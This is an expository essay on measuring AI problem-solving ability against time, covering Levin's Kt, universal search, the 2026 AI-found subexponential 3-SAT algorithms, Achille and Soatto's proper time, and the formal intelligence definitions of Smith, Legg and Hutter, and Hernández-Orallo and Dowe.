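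But depth isn't a measure of ability either. A short program could scramble a number for a thousand years and then print a million digits. If no faster method produces those digits, they are very deep but useless for solving anything. A deep object takes a lot of work to produce, but that work may not be worth doing. To measure ability, we still have to give the solver problems, and *Kt* is a better scale than depth for grading them.

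Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* is a set of probabilities that a predictor can start with before it sees any data. Ray Solomonoff had proposed using the probability that a universal machine prints a string when it runs a random program. That prior favours strings with short programs, however slow they are, and no program can compute it. The speed prior also favours fast programs. Of two programs of the same length, one that takes twice as long gets about half the weight. Hutter says the speed prior is to *Kt* what Solomonoff's probability is to *K*. A solver could use it to guess which explanation to try, and it is a reasonable choice if the data came from a process with limited time. It doesn't measure how hard a particular problem is or how good a particular solver is.

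### What a faster machine gains

A universal searcher that makes *s* steps a second for *T* seconds makes *sT* steps in total. It solves a problem if 2^*Kt* is at most *sT*, so it can solve problems with a *Kt* of up to about log₂(*sT*) bits. The factor of four in the search time lowers this limit by two bits, which we ignore here. At a billion steps a second, an hour allows 3.6 trillion steps, which gives a limit of about 42 bits. A machine a thousand times as fast has a limit of about 52 bits for the same hour.

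The gain of ten bits is the same at any starting point and doesn't depend on where the extra steps come from. Working for a thousand hours (about six weeks) instead of one has the same effect as using a chip a thousand times as fast or dividing the programs among a thousand machines. If hardware doubled in speed every two years, a universal searcher with a fixed time limit would gain five bits a decade.

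Blind search also gains ten bits from a thousandfold increase in speed, but those bits measure the length of the answer. Universal search can find a much longer answer if a short program prints it. For example, a 20-bit program that prints a million-bit answer in a million steps counts as about 40 bits, 20 for its length and about 20 for the logarithm of its running time, so the slower machine can find it.

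A solver that already has a good method can use all its time to run it instead of searching for one. The value of speed then depends on how the method's running time grows with the size *n* of the problem. The table shows the largest problem a solver can finish in an hour.

| Steps the method needs | Largest *n* at a billion steps a second | Largest *n* at a trillion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
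| *n*² | 1.9 million | 60 million |
| *n*³ | 15,300 | 153,000 |
| 2 to the power √*n* | 1,740 | 2,670 |
| 2ⁿ | 41 | 51 |

If we measure difficulty by the logarithm of the running time, the faster machine gains the same ten bits in every row, but the increase in problem size depends on how the running time grows with *n*. When the running time is polynomial, the faster machine multiplies the size it can handle, by 32 for *n*² and by 10 for *n*³. When the running time is 2ⁿ, it adds 10 to the size, and another thousandfold speedup would add only 10 more.

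Recht (2026) recounts in *Galactus the Devourer* how Jack Edmonds drew this contrast in 1965 when he tried to explain what was good about a new algorithm for matching, the problem of pairing off as many members of a group as possible when only some pairs are allowed. Listing every possible set of pairs and picking the largest always works, but the number of sets grows exponentially. Edmonds's method was much faster, but there was no accepted word for the difference, so he called the algorithm "good". Computer scientists later treated polynomial time as the standard for efficiency. Recht complains that they never defined efficiency rigorously, and the standard does give odd results at the extremes. A method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but needs more than 10³⁰ steps when *n* is 2.

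### 3-SAT and the long-run return to speed

The best-known problem that seems to take exponential time is 3-SAT, a form of satisfiability whose formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The chosen values must make every clause true, and *n* variables allow 2ⁿ choices. Any problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT, so progress on 3-SAT can carry over to other problems.

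Beame wrote in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* (2024) that the best algorithms still "barely improve on brute force". The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a conjecture based on this experience. Lance Fortnow gives the exact statement in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026): there is some constant *c* above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. If that were true, doubling a solver's speed could add at most 1/*c* variables to the largest formula it is sure to finish within a fixed time. A thousandfold increase would add at most about 10/*c*, regardless of the formula's size.

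The AI-produced proofs of October 2026 removed that ceiling. OpenAI's algorithm takes about

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, where *O* hides a constant factor in the exponent. An internal Claude model found another such algorithm on October 16 without human input, according to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both algorithms also count how many choices satisfy the formula, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any.

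The exponent now grows more slowly than *n*, so each doubling of speed eventually adds more variables than the last, and the number added grows without limit. It grows very slowly, though, roughly in proportion to √(log *n*)/log log *n*. Going from 2¹⁰⁰ variables to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes that ratio only five times as large.

Much faster algorithms may not exist. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose falling back on a conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. They prove that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power *n*¹⁻ᵋ steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because their exponent eventually exceeds *n*⁰·⁹⁹, or *n* to any other fixed power below 1. If the hypothesis holds, 3-SAT can never move up to the table's row for 2 to the power √*n*, and the long-run return to speed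 will always be close to what people expected before the refutation.

Szeider's comparison of OpenAI's algorithms with exhaustive search showed that the return hasn't changed for any formula that a computer could store. The comparison with the best existing methods is even less favourable. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that Anthropic's algorithm overtakes them on general formulas only at about 2 to the power 2.2 trillion variables. Improvements reduce the exponent to 8.6 billion. Majdoddin also shows that, under the paper's model, no algorithm in a broad class of the same design, including all the known constructions of this type, can overtake the best existing methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

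In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the refuting algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning. Practical solvers are based on this technique, which adds a new clause to the formula whenever the search reaches a dead end. They often do far better than the worst case because real formulas tend to have structure they can exploit, so a tester can't use a worst-case bound to determine how hard a particular formula is.

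The refutation also doesn't extend to every problem in NP. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of *n* given numbers add up to a target, or for the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through *n* cities, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Their best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿᐟ² and 2ⁿ steps, so a machine a thousand times as fast can handle about 20 more numbers or 10 more cities. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Independent Set, the problem of finding a large group of points in a network with no links between them, among the problems that do benefit. But for problems whose solutions must also form a single connected piece, the natural translation needs about *n* log *n* variables, which cancels the gain.

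### The constant, the machine and the exchange rate

The factor 2ˡ makes universal search almost useless in practice. For a method that takes 100 bits to write down, about twelve characters of text, the factor is about 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, the search would need some 40 trillion years to reach that method, even if the method itself took a single step. Because the factor is fixed, it can be ignored in a theorem about ever larger problems, but not in a test that lasts an hour.

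A different algorithm by Hutter removes the multiplying factor and the need for quick checking, but has an even larger fixed delay. Schmidhuber made practical versions of universal search by choosing the programming language carefully, starting with easy problems and reusing parts of earlier solutions. These methods give the searcher a head start. *Kt* is therefore best understood as the difficulty of a problem for a searcher whose only head start is its programming language, and as an upper limit on the difficulty for one with useful knowledge.

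Checking can also be slow. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts the search to tasks that involve chance, where the same program can take a different number of steps each time it runs. One success at such a task may be luck, so the searcher has to repeat the trial, which adds to the time spent on every candidate.

Changing the universal machine can shift both *K* and *Kt* by the length of a translator, and it may also slow the program down, which increases *Kt*. Lu and Oliveira estimate that a program that takes *t* steps slows by a factor of about log *t*. For a billion steps, that is a factor of 30, which adds about five bits to *Kt*. The translator usually matters more, because its length can far exceed the roughly 90 bits that running time could add even over the age of the universe. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) concludes that the difference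 between *K* and *Kt* is too small to observe against this uncertainty. A tester can avoid this problem by using one machine for all the problems being ranked, but the ranking might be different on another machine.

Universal search gives a reason to add one bit for each doubling of running time, rather than half a bit or two bits. Levin shows that an algorithm can list every object with a *Kt* of *n* bits in about 2ⁿ steps, and that, apart from a constant, no lower measure has this property. If a doubling added only half a bit, a short program at level *n* could run for almost 2²ⁿ steps, and making the list could take that long.

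The *Kt* rate is much harder to defend for a solver that keeps what it finds. Suppose that a million-bit library of lemmas lets a program prove theorems a thousand times as fast. The library adds a million bits to the program's length and takes only about ten bits off the running-time term, so *Kt* rises sharply. That is appropriate for a searcher that has to find the library by trial and error to prove one theorem. But a mathematician who already has the library on disk doesn't need to find it again, and can use it to prove every later theorem a thousand times as fast.

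## How learning turns stored information into saved time

A library of lemmas that makes every later proof a thousand times as fast is clearly worth having, even though it adds a million bits to *Kt*. Achille and Soatto propose a theory that values stored information by the time it saves. It covers problems whose solutions can be checked, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Blind search eventually solves any such problem that has a solution, so training can't improve a solver's final accuracy, but it can help the solver finish sooner. Achille and Soatto therefore measure what a solver has learned by how much shorter its search becomes.

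### How experience shortens a search

Universal search gives every program a fixed share of the time that depends only on its length. In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, written in the mid-1980s, Solomonoff (2013) replaced these fixed shares with probabilities that the solver updates after every problem. If a solution has probability *p* and takes time *t* to generate and check, the search takes less than 2*t*/*p*. A faster computer reduces *t*, and experience increases *p* because the solver gives short codes, and therefore higher probabilities, to sequences of operations that have worked before.

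One of Solomonoff's examples is a machine that learns arithmetic notation. It is given lines such as "35, 41, +: 76" and looks for a short program that computes the last number from the first three entries. Programs are built from seven instructions, three that refer to the entries and four that add, subtract, multiply or divide. The right program for this line is "first entry, second entry, add". If all seven instructions are equally likely at each position, its probability is 1/7 × 1/7 × 1/7, or 1/343. After many examples, the machine learns that correct programs nearly always begin with the first entry and then the second, which raises the probability to about 1/7. Once it also learns that a plus sign goes with "add", the probability is close to 1. The limit on search time falls from 686*t* to about 14*t* and then to about 2*t*.

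Solomonoff's machine would spend about as long compressing each new solution into its probabilities as it had spent finding the solution. Very little of this existed as software at the time. In 2002, Schmidhuber reported a working system in *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* that stores successful programs and reuses their code in later searches. The system learned a method that solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, for any number of disks.

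### Proper time

Language models reason by writing text one token at a time, usually choosing each token partly at random. The randomness makes their running time hard to define, because a lucky run can be very short. Suppose a problem has a 40-bit answer that only brute force can find. One solver tries all 2⁴⁰ candidates. Another guesses the first 20 bits at random and searches the remaining 20. Its runs are about a million times shorter, but only about one in a million succeeds, so it takes about as long on average to find the answer.

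Achille and Soatto deal with this by dividing the length of a run by its probability. They call the result *proper time*:

$$\tau = \min_h \frac{T(h)}{\nu(h)}$$

Here *h* is a sequence of steps that ends in a correct answer, such as a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). *T*(*h*) is the number of steps, and ν(*h*) is the probability that the solver takes exactly those steps. Both solvers in the example have a proper time of 2⁴⁰.

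The base-2 logarithm of proper time is log₂ *T*(*h*) plus log₂ 1/ν(*h*). The second term is the number of bits needed to encode *h* with a code based on the solver's probabilities. Proper time therefore has the same form as *Kt*, except that the solver's probabilities replace the coin-toss probabilities that set each program's share of the time in universal search.

Achille and Soatto prove that a deterministic search can find the solution by visiting at most 2τ states if it can look up the probabilities. The search keeps many partial chains of thought open and always extends the one with the lowest ratio of length to probability. Rerunning a model until it succeeds can take far longer, because a single run that never ends uses up all the time. They conclude that a language model is not an optimal solver by itself and needs a search procedure around it.

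The formula counts only the single best chain, which is a drawback for real models. If a correct chain has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.9, the whole chain has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. The model may still solve the problem on most runs by writing one of the many other correct chains. A second version of the formula adds the probabilities of all successful chains. Achille and Soatto say their results extend to this version, but they state the main theorems for single chains.

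### Twenty shared bits

Let ℓ(*h*) be the number of bits needed to encode a solution before training, and ℓ(*h*|*D*) the number after training on data *D*. The solution has the same number of steps in both cases, so *T*(*h*) cancels when we divide one proper time by the other. This leaves

$$\log_2 \text{speed-up} = \ell(h) - \ell(h|D) = I(h:D)$$

where *I*(*h*:*D*) is the algorithmic mutual information between the solution and the data, the number of bits by which knowing *D* shortens the description of *h*.

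Suppose a solution takes 1,000 steps to run and 50 bits to encode. Searching for it takes about 2⁵⁰ × 1,000 steps, or 36 years at a billion steps a second. If training reduces the encoding to 30 bits, the search takes about 2³⁰ × 1,000 steps, or 18 minutes. The 20 bits saved make the search about a million (2²⁰) times faster, so the problem now fits within a one-hour time budget.

The equation also applies to hints. Achille and Soatto calculate that ten relevant bits in a prompt, which is only a few tokens, make the search about 1,024 times faster. A prompt with a complete plan removes the need to search, as does training data that contains the answer. The equation doesn't distinguish a memorised answer from a good method, so a tester still needs fresh problems.

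Perrier (2026), in *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*, distinguishes storing answers from storing structure by considering whole classes of problems. A lookup table of past answers gives no lasting speed-up on a class that keeps growing, because the stored cases become a fraction of the class that shrinks toward zero. For a solver that stores some of the class's structure, Perrier proves that the logarithm of the speed-up is at most the information the stored structure shares with a description of the class, plus a constant.

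The stored information can be much larger than the saving. In Perrier's example, every formula in a class has 100 variables and the same 1,024 solutions, which follow a regular pattern. Describing the pattern takes about 1,100 bits. A solver that stores this description can list the solutions by going through 2¹⁰ cases instead of 2¹⁰⁰. That reduces the number of cases by a factor of about 2⁹⁰, a saving of only about 90 bits.

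Training can also save time by shortening the solution. The equation leaves this out because it compares the same chain before and after training. Achille and Soatto give the example of the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into its frequencies. A model that knows the method may still write thousands of tokens to carry it out, but with a suitable tool it can do it in one step.

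### Knowledge that a solver could have derived

The objection to program length was that it measures declarative knowledge but not what a solver can do within a fixed time. The speed-up equation counts a stored bit only if it shortens the search for the solution in question. A million random bits therefore contribute zero bits, while the million-bit library of lemmas contributes about ten bits for each theorem it helps prove a thousand times as fast.

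This answers the objection only if ℓ is the code length for an actual solver, which has limited time to work out the consequences of what it knows. Achille and Soatto also estimate the best that any solver could achieve, using the Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*h*) as the code length of *h*. The objection still applies to this ideal version, because the library follows from the axioms and so has a low *K* itself. It can't share more than that many bits with any proof, so an ideal solver gains almost nothing from working things out in advance.

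The difference matters for whether a system can teach itself. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves that no algorithm, even a randomized one, can reliably create from nothing an object that shares a lot of information with a target. So in the ideal sense, the shared information has to come from outside. But *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that a deeper search "can increase computational access to consequences already implicit in fixed data". For example, AlphaZero's practice games may add hardly any information in the ideal sense, but a player with one minute per move can use their results, which it could not have worked out in that minute.

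The version for actual solvers is also easier to measure. A tester can't calculate *K*, but can compare the probabilities that a language model gives to one correct chain of thought before and after training. But the result would apply only to that chain of thought, and could differ a lot from the change in how long the model takes to find any correct answer.

### How much there is to learn

Achille and Soatto next ask how large the speed-up can become with unlimited data. Suppose a source *q* produces solutions independently of one another. Past solutions can help with the next one only by revealing something about *q*, and *K*(*q*) bits describe *q* completely, so

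$$\log_2 \text{speed-up} \le K(q)$$

If a 20-bit program describes the source, no amount of training data can make the search more than about a million times faster, apart from a constant factor.

In the extreme case, a source gives each solution *h* a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ⁽ʰ⁾, so simple solutions are common. Many theorists have taken this as a model of the real world. A few lines are enough to define the source, so there is almost nothing to learn about it, even though its solutions can be complicated. The chance that *n* past solutions share more than *k* bits with the next one is at most a constant times *n* × 2⁻ᵏ. For a million past solutions and 40 bits, this bound is about one in a million times the constant. Achille and Soatto conclude that learning saves the most time when the source is complex, contrary to the usual view that simplicity helps learning.

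However, the bound holds for the ideal version and not for every actual solver. An actual solver can learn a great deal from a simple source if it hasn't already found the pattern. Suppose a source always gives the same million-bit answer, 010101 and so on, which a very short program can describe. A solver that starts by treating each bit as a coin toss needs a million bits to encode the answer. After seeing it once, the solver may need almost none, a saving of nearly a million bits, which is far more than *K*(*q*).

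For real data, Achille and Soatto rely on an assumption about text called Hilberg's law. It states that the information shared by two neighbouring passages of *n* tokens each grows in proportion to *n*ᵝ, where β is between 0 and 1, and never stops growing. They extend the law to *n* tokens of training data and a solution of *m* tokens. When *n* is much larger than *m*, this gives

$$\log_2 \text{speed-up} \approx m^\beta - \beta\,\frac{m}{n^{1-\beta}}$$

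if we set the constant of proportionality to 1. The first term is the most that training can save, and it is larger for longer solutions. The second is the part still missing because the training data is finite.

Achille and Soatto put β at about 0.8 for natural language. A solution of 10,000 tokens could then gain at most about 1,585 bits. Training on 100,000 tokens would give about half of that, and training on 100 million would give about 1,380 bits. Achille and Soatto estimate that 100,000 tokens are enough to approach the maximum, but they get this by raising the solution's length to the power 1.25. Their formula gives a power of 5, so approaching the maximum would take about 10²⁰ tokens. They warn that their estimate is too low for a model trained from scratch, partly because it assumes a model recognises and memorises every useful fact the first time it appears.

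The law itself is also uncertain. According to Achille and Soatto, measurements of real text support it, but no finite amount of text can show that the shared information keeps growing forever. They use an artificial example, the Santa Fe process, to show that the law is at least possible. The process starts with an endless list of yes-or-no facts, each settled by a coin toss. The text consists of statements of these facts, a few of which come up very often and most very rarely. A text of *n* statements contains roughly *n*ᵝ different facts, and a solver that remembers a fact can predict it whenever it comes up again.

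These facts resemble the entries in a random telephone directory, which a solver can only memorise. Achille and Soatto suggest thinking of them as theorems or pieces of code that a solver can reuse. But theorems follow from axioms, so even an endless supply of them doesn't provide endless information in the ideal sense. The example supports the scaling law much better for facts than for methods.

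### When learning becomes unnecessary

If an untrained search takes *L* steps and the budget is *T* steps, the solver needs at least log₂(*L*/*T*) bits of useful information to finish in time. The 50-bit solution above takes an untrained solver about 2⁶⁰ steps, so a solver needs at least 20 bits with a budget of 2⁴⁰ steps, 10 bits with 2⁵⁰, and none with 2⁶⁰. This theorem explains how "savants" can succeed by brute force alone.

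The same calculation helps interpret a score on a timed test. Blind search at a million candidates a second scores 31 bits in an hour, so a solver that reliably finds 45-bit answers in the same time and at the same rate must have at least 13 bits of useful information about each answer. The score doesn't show whether those bits come from training, the solver's original design or clues in the problem.

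Achille and Soatto similarly expect that as AI models grow, the amount of information they learn will first rise, because larger models can store more, and then fall, because a larger time budget leaves less need for it. The paper illustrates this with a sketched curve and reports no experiments. The theorem shows only that a solver with enough time doesn't need to learn. A large model might still learn a great deal, because training can reward knowledge the model doesn't need.

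In *Intelligence isn’t about parameter count. It’s about time*, an article for general readers, Soatto states flatly that as AI models grow larger "they become less insightful, not more". The theorems don't establish this for any existing model. Brute force is also far out of reach on hard problems. If an untrained search takes 2³⁰⁰ steps, a computer that had taken a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have needed more than 200 bits of useful information to finish by now.

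The proposed remedy is to penalise a model during training for the time it takes. Achille and Soatto say that developers of many reasoning models already do something like this, mainly to save money. They predict that it also improves what the models learn. Training the same model with and without the penalty, then comparing the two versions on new problems, could test that prediction. The right size of the penalty depends on the task. Soatto contrasts scientific discovery, which can take centuries, with automated trading, where milliseconds matter.

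### Counting experience instead of running time

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two programs play Go equally well at one minute per move, but one learned from a hundred games and the other from a million. A timed test of Go would give them the same score, but by Chollet's definition the program that learned from a hundred games is more intelligent, if both started with the same knowledge.

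Knowledge raises a solver's score on a timed test because it saves time, whereas Chollet's definition adjusts for what the solver already knows. A tester who wants to know what a solver can do today has reason to prefer the timed test. The amount of experience behind the solver's present skill is important evidence for predicting how it would handle an unfamiliar job.

Chollet expresses the definition in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. One part of it, the *generalisation difficulty* of a task, is the length of the shortest program that turns the best solution for the training tasks into a solution for the new task, divided by the length of the shortest program that produces the new solution from nothing. This ratio is near 0 if the training solution provides almost everything the new solution needs, and 1 if it doesn't help.

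Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, finds this formalism unconvincing. Chollet proves no theorems with it, and no program can compute the lengths or even approximate them to within a fixed error. The ratio also depends heavily on the programming language. If the two lengths are 1 bit and 100 bits, the difficulty is 1/100. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, those lengths become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and the difficulty is almost 1. Gurevich accepts that a tester could in principle fix a sensible language, and thinks Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on the formalism.

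The equation for speed-up is less vulnerable to this example because it uses the difference between the two lengths, which is 99 bits in both languages, instead of their ratio. Other changes of language, such as adding a single command that prints the solution, can still affect the difference.

Psychologists make a related distinction between *crystallised* intelligence, which consists of acquired knowledge and skills, and *fluid* intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. One proposal for AI systems defines crystallised intelligence as how well a system performs with very little computation, such as a single pass through a neural network. It defines fluid intelligence as how much the system's performance improves when it uses all the computation available.

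AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, has a network that can suggest a move almost at once. A search through possible continuations then improves on the suggestion. When the network trains on games played with the help of this search, it learns to suggest some of the better moves immediately, so the program can find them with very little computation instead of a long search.

The two quantities are hard to separate, because a better network also helps the search focus on promising moves. The definition of fluid intelligence also implies, oddly, that a system that answered every test question correctly at the first attempt would have none, because extra computation could not improve its score. A tester would have to add harder problems to find out how well it reasons.

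## Formal definitions that put a system against the clock

A definition based on a timed test has to specify who sets the problems, how answers earn points and whose time counts. Warren Smith, Legg and Hutter, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, and Bill Hibbard have each done this mathematically, and they account for time in quite different ways.

### Smith's score after time T

Smith's definition has three parts. A problem generator prints an endless series of problems, each with some secret data that the solver never sees, such as the two primes behind a number to be factored. A solution checker reads the problem, the secret data and the solver's answer, and awards a whole number of points. The third part is the solver, which Smith calls the entity under test. The three parts exchange only strings of bits, and the solver has to work out from the points what kind of problem it faces. It can submit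 any number of trial answers, but only the last one before it requests the next problem counts.

If $S_k$ is the number of points for problem *k*, the score after time *T* is

$$\text{score}(T) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} S_k$$

where *K* is the number of problems the solver has finished by then. Time enters only through *K*, because the formal definition sets no deadline for a single problem. Suppose one solver takes a minute per problem and earns 1 point each time, while another takes ten minutes and earns 5. After an hour the quick one leads by 60 points to 30. If the better answers earned 20 points each, the slow one would lead by 120 to 60. The checker's points therefore set the exchange rate between speed and quality.

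Smith added up points by time instead of by problem because some tasks may have an endless series of methods, each slower than the last but with better answers. If only the number of problems mattered, a solver would always gain by switching to a slower method, and its running time could grow without limit. Smith's formal statement does not count each problem as one time step, although Legg and Hutter (2007) describe the test that way in *Universal Intelligence*. Counting that way would remove running time from the test.

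The generator and the checker must both run in polynomial time, so the test contains only checkable problems. Smith considers two ways to include other problems. The first is to let two solvers play each other at a game such as chess, where a tester who can't judge the moves can still check that they are legal. This covers problems that are probably harder than NP, but it only compares the players. The second is for solvers to mark one another's work, such as theories of cosmology. Smith rejects this because six mediocre solvers with the same weaknesses could give each other high marks and outvote two excellent ones. Smith would instead require a theory or a flood protection plan to come with a proof that it meets agreed criteria, and anyone could check the proof.

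Smith argues that little of importance is lost, because a program that solved every NP problem could find any proof of up to 500 pages and would be a far better mathematician than any human. This shows that a perfect score would be impressive, but it is less useful for interpreting the middle of the scale, where all real solvers would score.

A short generator program also removes an ambiguity in ordinary IQ tests. Smith justifies each of 17, 19, 21 and 25 as the next number after 1, 3, 7, 13. If a program produces the series, the right answer is whatever the program prints next, and a solver with enough examples can rule out the other simple explanations.

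### One program that competes with all the others

A solver could be good at cubes and bad at integrals, so Smith's definition seems to give a separate kind of intelligence for every test. Smith calls one solver more intelligent than another overall if, as *T* grows without limit, it does at least as well on every test and better on some. Most pairs of solvers probably can't be compared this way.

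No solver can get the maximum score on every test. For example, the checker for problem *N* could require an answer of *N* bits and give one point if it matched *N* fresh coin tosses. Over an endless test, the expected total would be at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, while the maximum is infinite. Smith therefore compares solvers with each other instead of with the maximum score.

The main theorem states that one program can compete with every other polynomial-time program on every test. In the long run, its expected score is at least equal to its rival's, it uses at most a constant factor more computing time, and its memory grows no faster than in proportion to time. The program works by looking for its rivals:

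1. After each problem, add a new candidate program to a growing collection.
2. Run the candidates on all the past problems and estimate the score each would have had by now, allowing for the time it takes.
3. Answer the next problem with the candidate that has the best estimate.
4. Spend half the time on answering and half on looking for better candidates.

The search eventually reaches any given rival, and from then on the program uses that rival or something at least as good. Splitting the time in half slows the program by a factor of two, and Smith shows that gradually reducing the time spent searching brings this factor as close to one as desired.

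The search eventually finds a rival's code, but if that code is ℓ bits long, finding it takes about 2^ℓ steps. Smith estimates in a companion paper that the biological blueprint for human intelligence takes either 2.4 million or 32 million bits, depending on which parts of the genome matter. Even with the lower figure, the number of steps needed to find a program of that length has more than 700,000 digits.

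Smith also argues that no better method exists for the worst case. A cipher with an *N*-bit key can be regarded as a program with an *N*-bit description, and cryptographers believe that finding the key of a good cipher takes about 2ᴺ steps. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't appear to change this. The cipher in Smith's example scrambles *N* bits in each of *N* rounds, so translating it into 3-SAT would create at least about *N*² variables. With that many variables, the new 3-SAT algorithms would take longer than trying every key.

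The theorem also reveals a weakness in the definition. Smith notes that the universal competitor is a short program that someone could write out in full in C. As *T* goes to infinity, this program does at least as well as the best polynomial-time mathematician anyone could build, just as blind search solves every solvable checkable problem given unlimited time. Smith holds that the final level of competence matters, not the initial one. The score after a definite time *T* does distinguish the program from the mathematician, but Smith doesn't say which *T* to use. Smith also gives no definite list of tests, because researchers are supposed to contribute their own to a common pool. Legg and Hutter therefore consider the definition not fully specified.

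### Universal intelligence, which leaves the solver's time out

Legg and Hutter replace problems and answers with environments that respond to what the solver does. In each round the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the solver chooses an action. The environment can be a game, a maze or a sequence to predict. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of a solver π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

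Here *E* is the set of all environments whose behaviour a program can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of π in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe therefore gets about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10.

One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a playground slide. In round *k*, resting at the bottom earns a reward of 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down after a climb earns 2⁻ᵏ. A solver that considers only the next reward rests forever and collects 1/16 in total. A solver that plans one round ahead alternates between climbing and sliding, starting with a climb in round 1, and collects 1/3. If describing the slide takes 20 bits, planning ahead adds about a quarter of a millionth to Υ. The solver can take a microsecond or a century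 over each decision without changing Υ, because the next round doesn't begin until it acts.

In the formula, the solver can be any rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action, and it doesn't have to be a program. The formula measures how quickly the solver learns, counted in rounds. Since the rewards have a fixed total, a solver that wastes the early rounds may never recover what it missed.

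Legg and Hutter considered adding a limit on resources to their definition and called it "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if physics already limits every real machine, the definition doesn't need to add a limit. They also argue that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say the resulting machines weren't intelligent on the grounds that they used so much computation. Nor would a rat with human abilities count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They regard efficiency as an important goal for AI research but not as part of intelligence.

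The "superfluous" half of this argument works only for machines that someone has built. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible Υ but cannot physically exist. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, weights each by 2⁻ᴷ, and takes the action with the highest expected reward, which no program can do.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) uses a code-breaking example to show how much it matters that the definition leaves out computing time. RSA is a widely used cipher that is easy to break for anyone who can factor a certain large number. The rule for decoding a message from the public number takes only a few lines to describe, so AIXI has very little to learn and can read the messages after a few rounds. It does so by factoring the number, which would take any practical computer far too long, but the definition does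 not count that time. Hutter presents separating efficiency in data from efficiency in computing time as one of the ideas that made an elegant theory possible.

### AIXItl and its price

Hutter also constructed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of length at most *l* that use at most *t* computing steps per round. Ideally, an agent would use *t* steps per round and be at least as intelligent as every other program that uses *t* steps. Hutter doubts that such an agent exists and settles for one that uses more steps.

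The obvious plan is to run every program of up to *l* bits for *t* steps and follow the best suggestion. The difficulty is in knowing which suggestion is best. Hutter requires each program to state, along with its action, how much future reward it expects. A program could simply exaggerate, so AIXItl accepts only programs that provably never overrate themselves. The construction runs as follows:

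1. Write out every string of a chosen length *l*ₚ and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overstates its expected reward.
2. Discard the programs longer than *l*.
3. In each round, run every remaining program for at most *t* steps. Any program that hasn't finished by then counts as promising a reward of zero.
4. Take the action recommended by the program that promises the most.

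Hutter proves that AIXItl is "effectively" at least as intelligent as any program within these limits that has a proof short enough to find. "Effectively" means that programs are ranked by the reward they can be proven to earn, not the reward they would actually get. A program that plays very well but has no justification for its moves would therefore rank below a mediocre one with a good proof. Hutter doubts that good decisions can ever be completely separated from their justification at higher levels of complexity, but concedes that turning the justification into a proven estimate could take unreasonably long. Another problem is that AIXItl can switch programs in every round, and as Hutter points out, it is hard to take over a chess game from a player with a different plan.

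Each round takes about 2ˡ × *t* steps. With *l* = 100 bits and *t* = 1,000,000 steps, that is about 10³⁶ steps per action. Before the first round, AIXItl also has to check all the proofs, which takes about *l*ₚ² × 2 to the power *l*ₚ steps. The proofs are typically much longer than the programs, so this check takes even longer. With proofs of 1,000 bits, it takes more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

The time limit in AIXItl's name applies to the programs it chooses from, and AIXItl itself exceeds that limit by a factor of 2ˡ. In a test that allowed *t* steps per action, it would still be running its first candidates when the time ran out. It beats every program with a small time budget only because it uses far more time itself. Universal search has the same exponential factor, and Hutter expects that removing it without giving up universality "will almost certainly be a very difficult task".

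### A test that adjusts to the solver

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) try to turn Legg and Hutter's formula into a usable test. The formula has infinitely many environments, infinitely many rounds and a complexity measure that no program can compute. Sampling a few environments doesn't solve the problem, because the weights fall so quickly with complexity that roughly 16 environments, those with a complexity of up to 4 bits, would carry about 95 percent of the weight. Many simple environments are also useless for testing, since they give the same reward whatever the solver does.

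Hernández-Orallo and Dowe admit only environments in which the solver's actions can still affect its rewards at every point. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and each environment must be balanced, meaning that random actions earn 0 on average. They measure an environment's complexity with a variant of *Kt* that counts both the length of its program and its longest response time. The environment should respond immediately, so that any delay is due to the solver.

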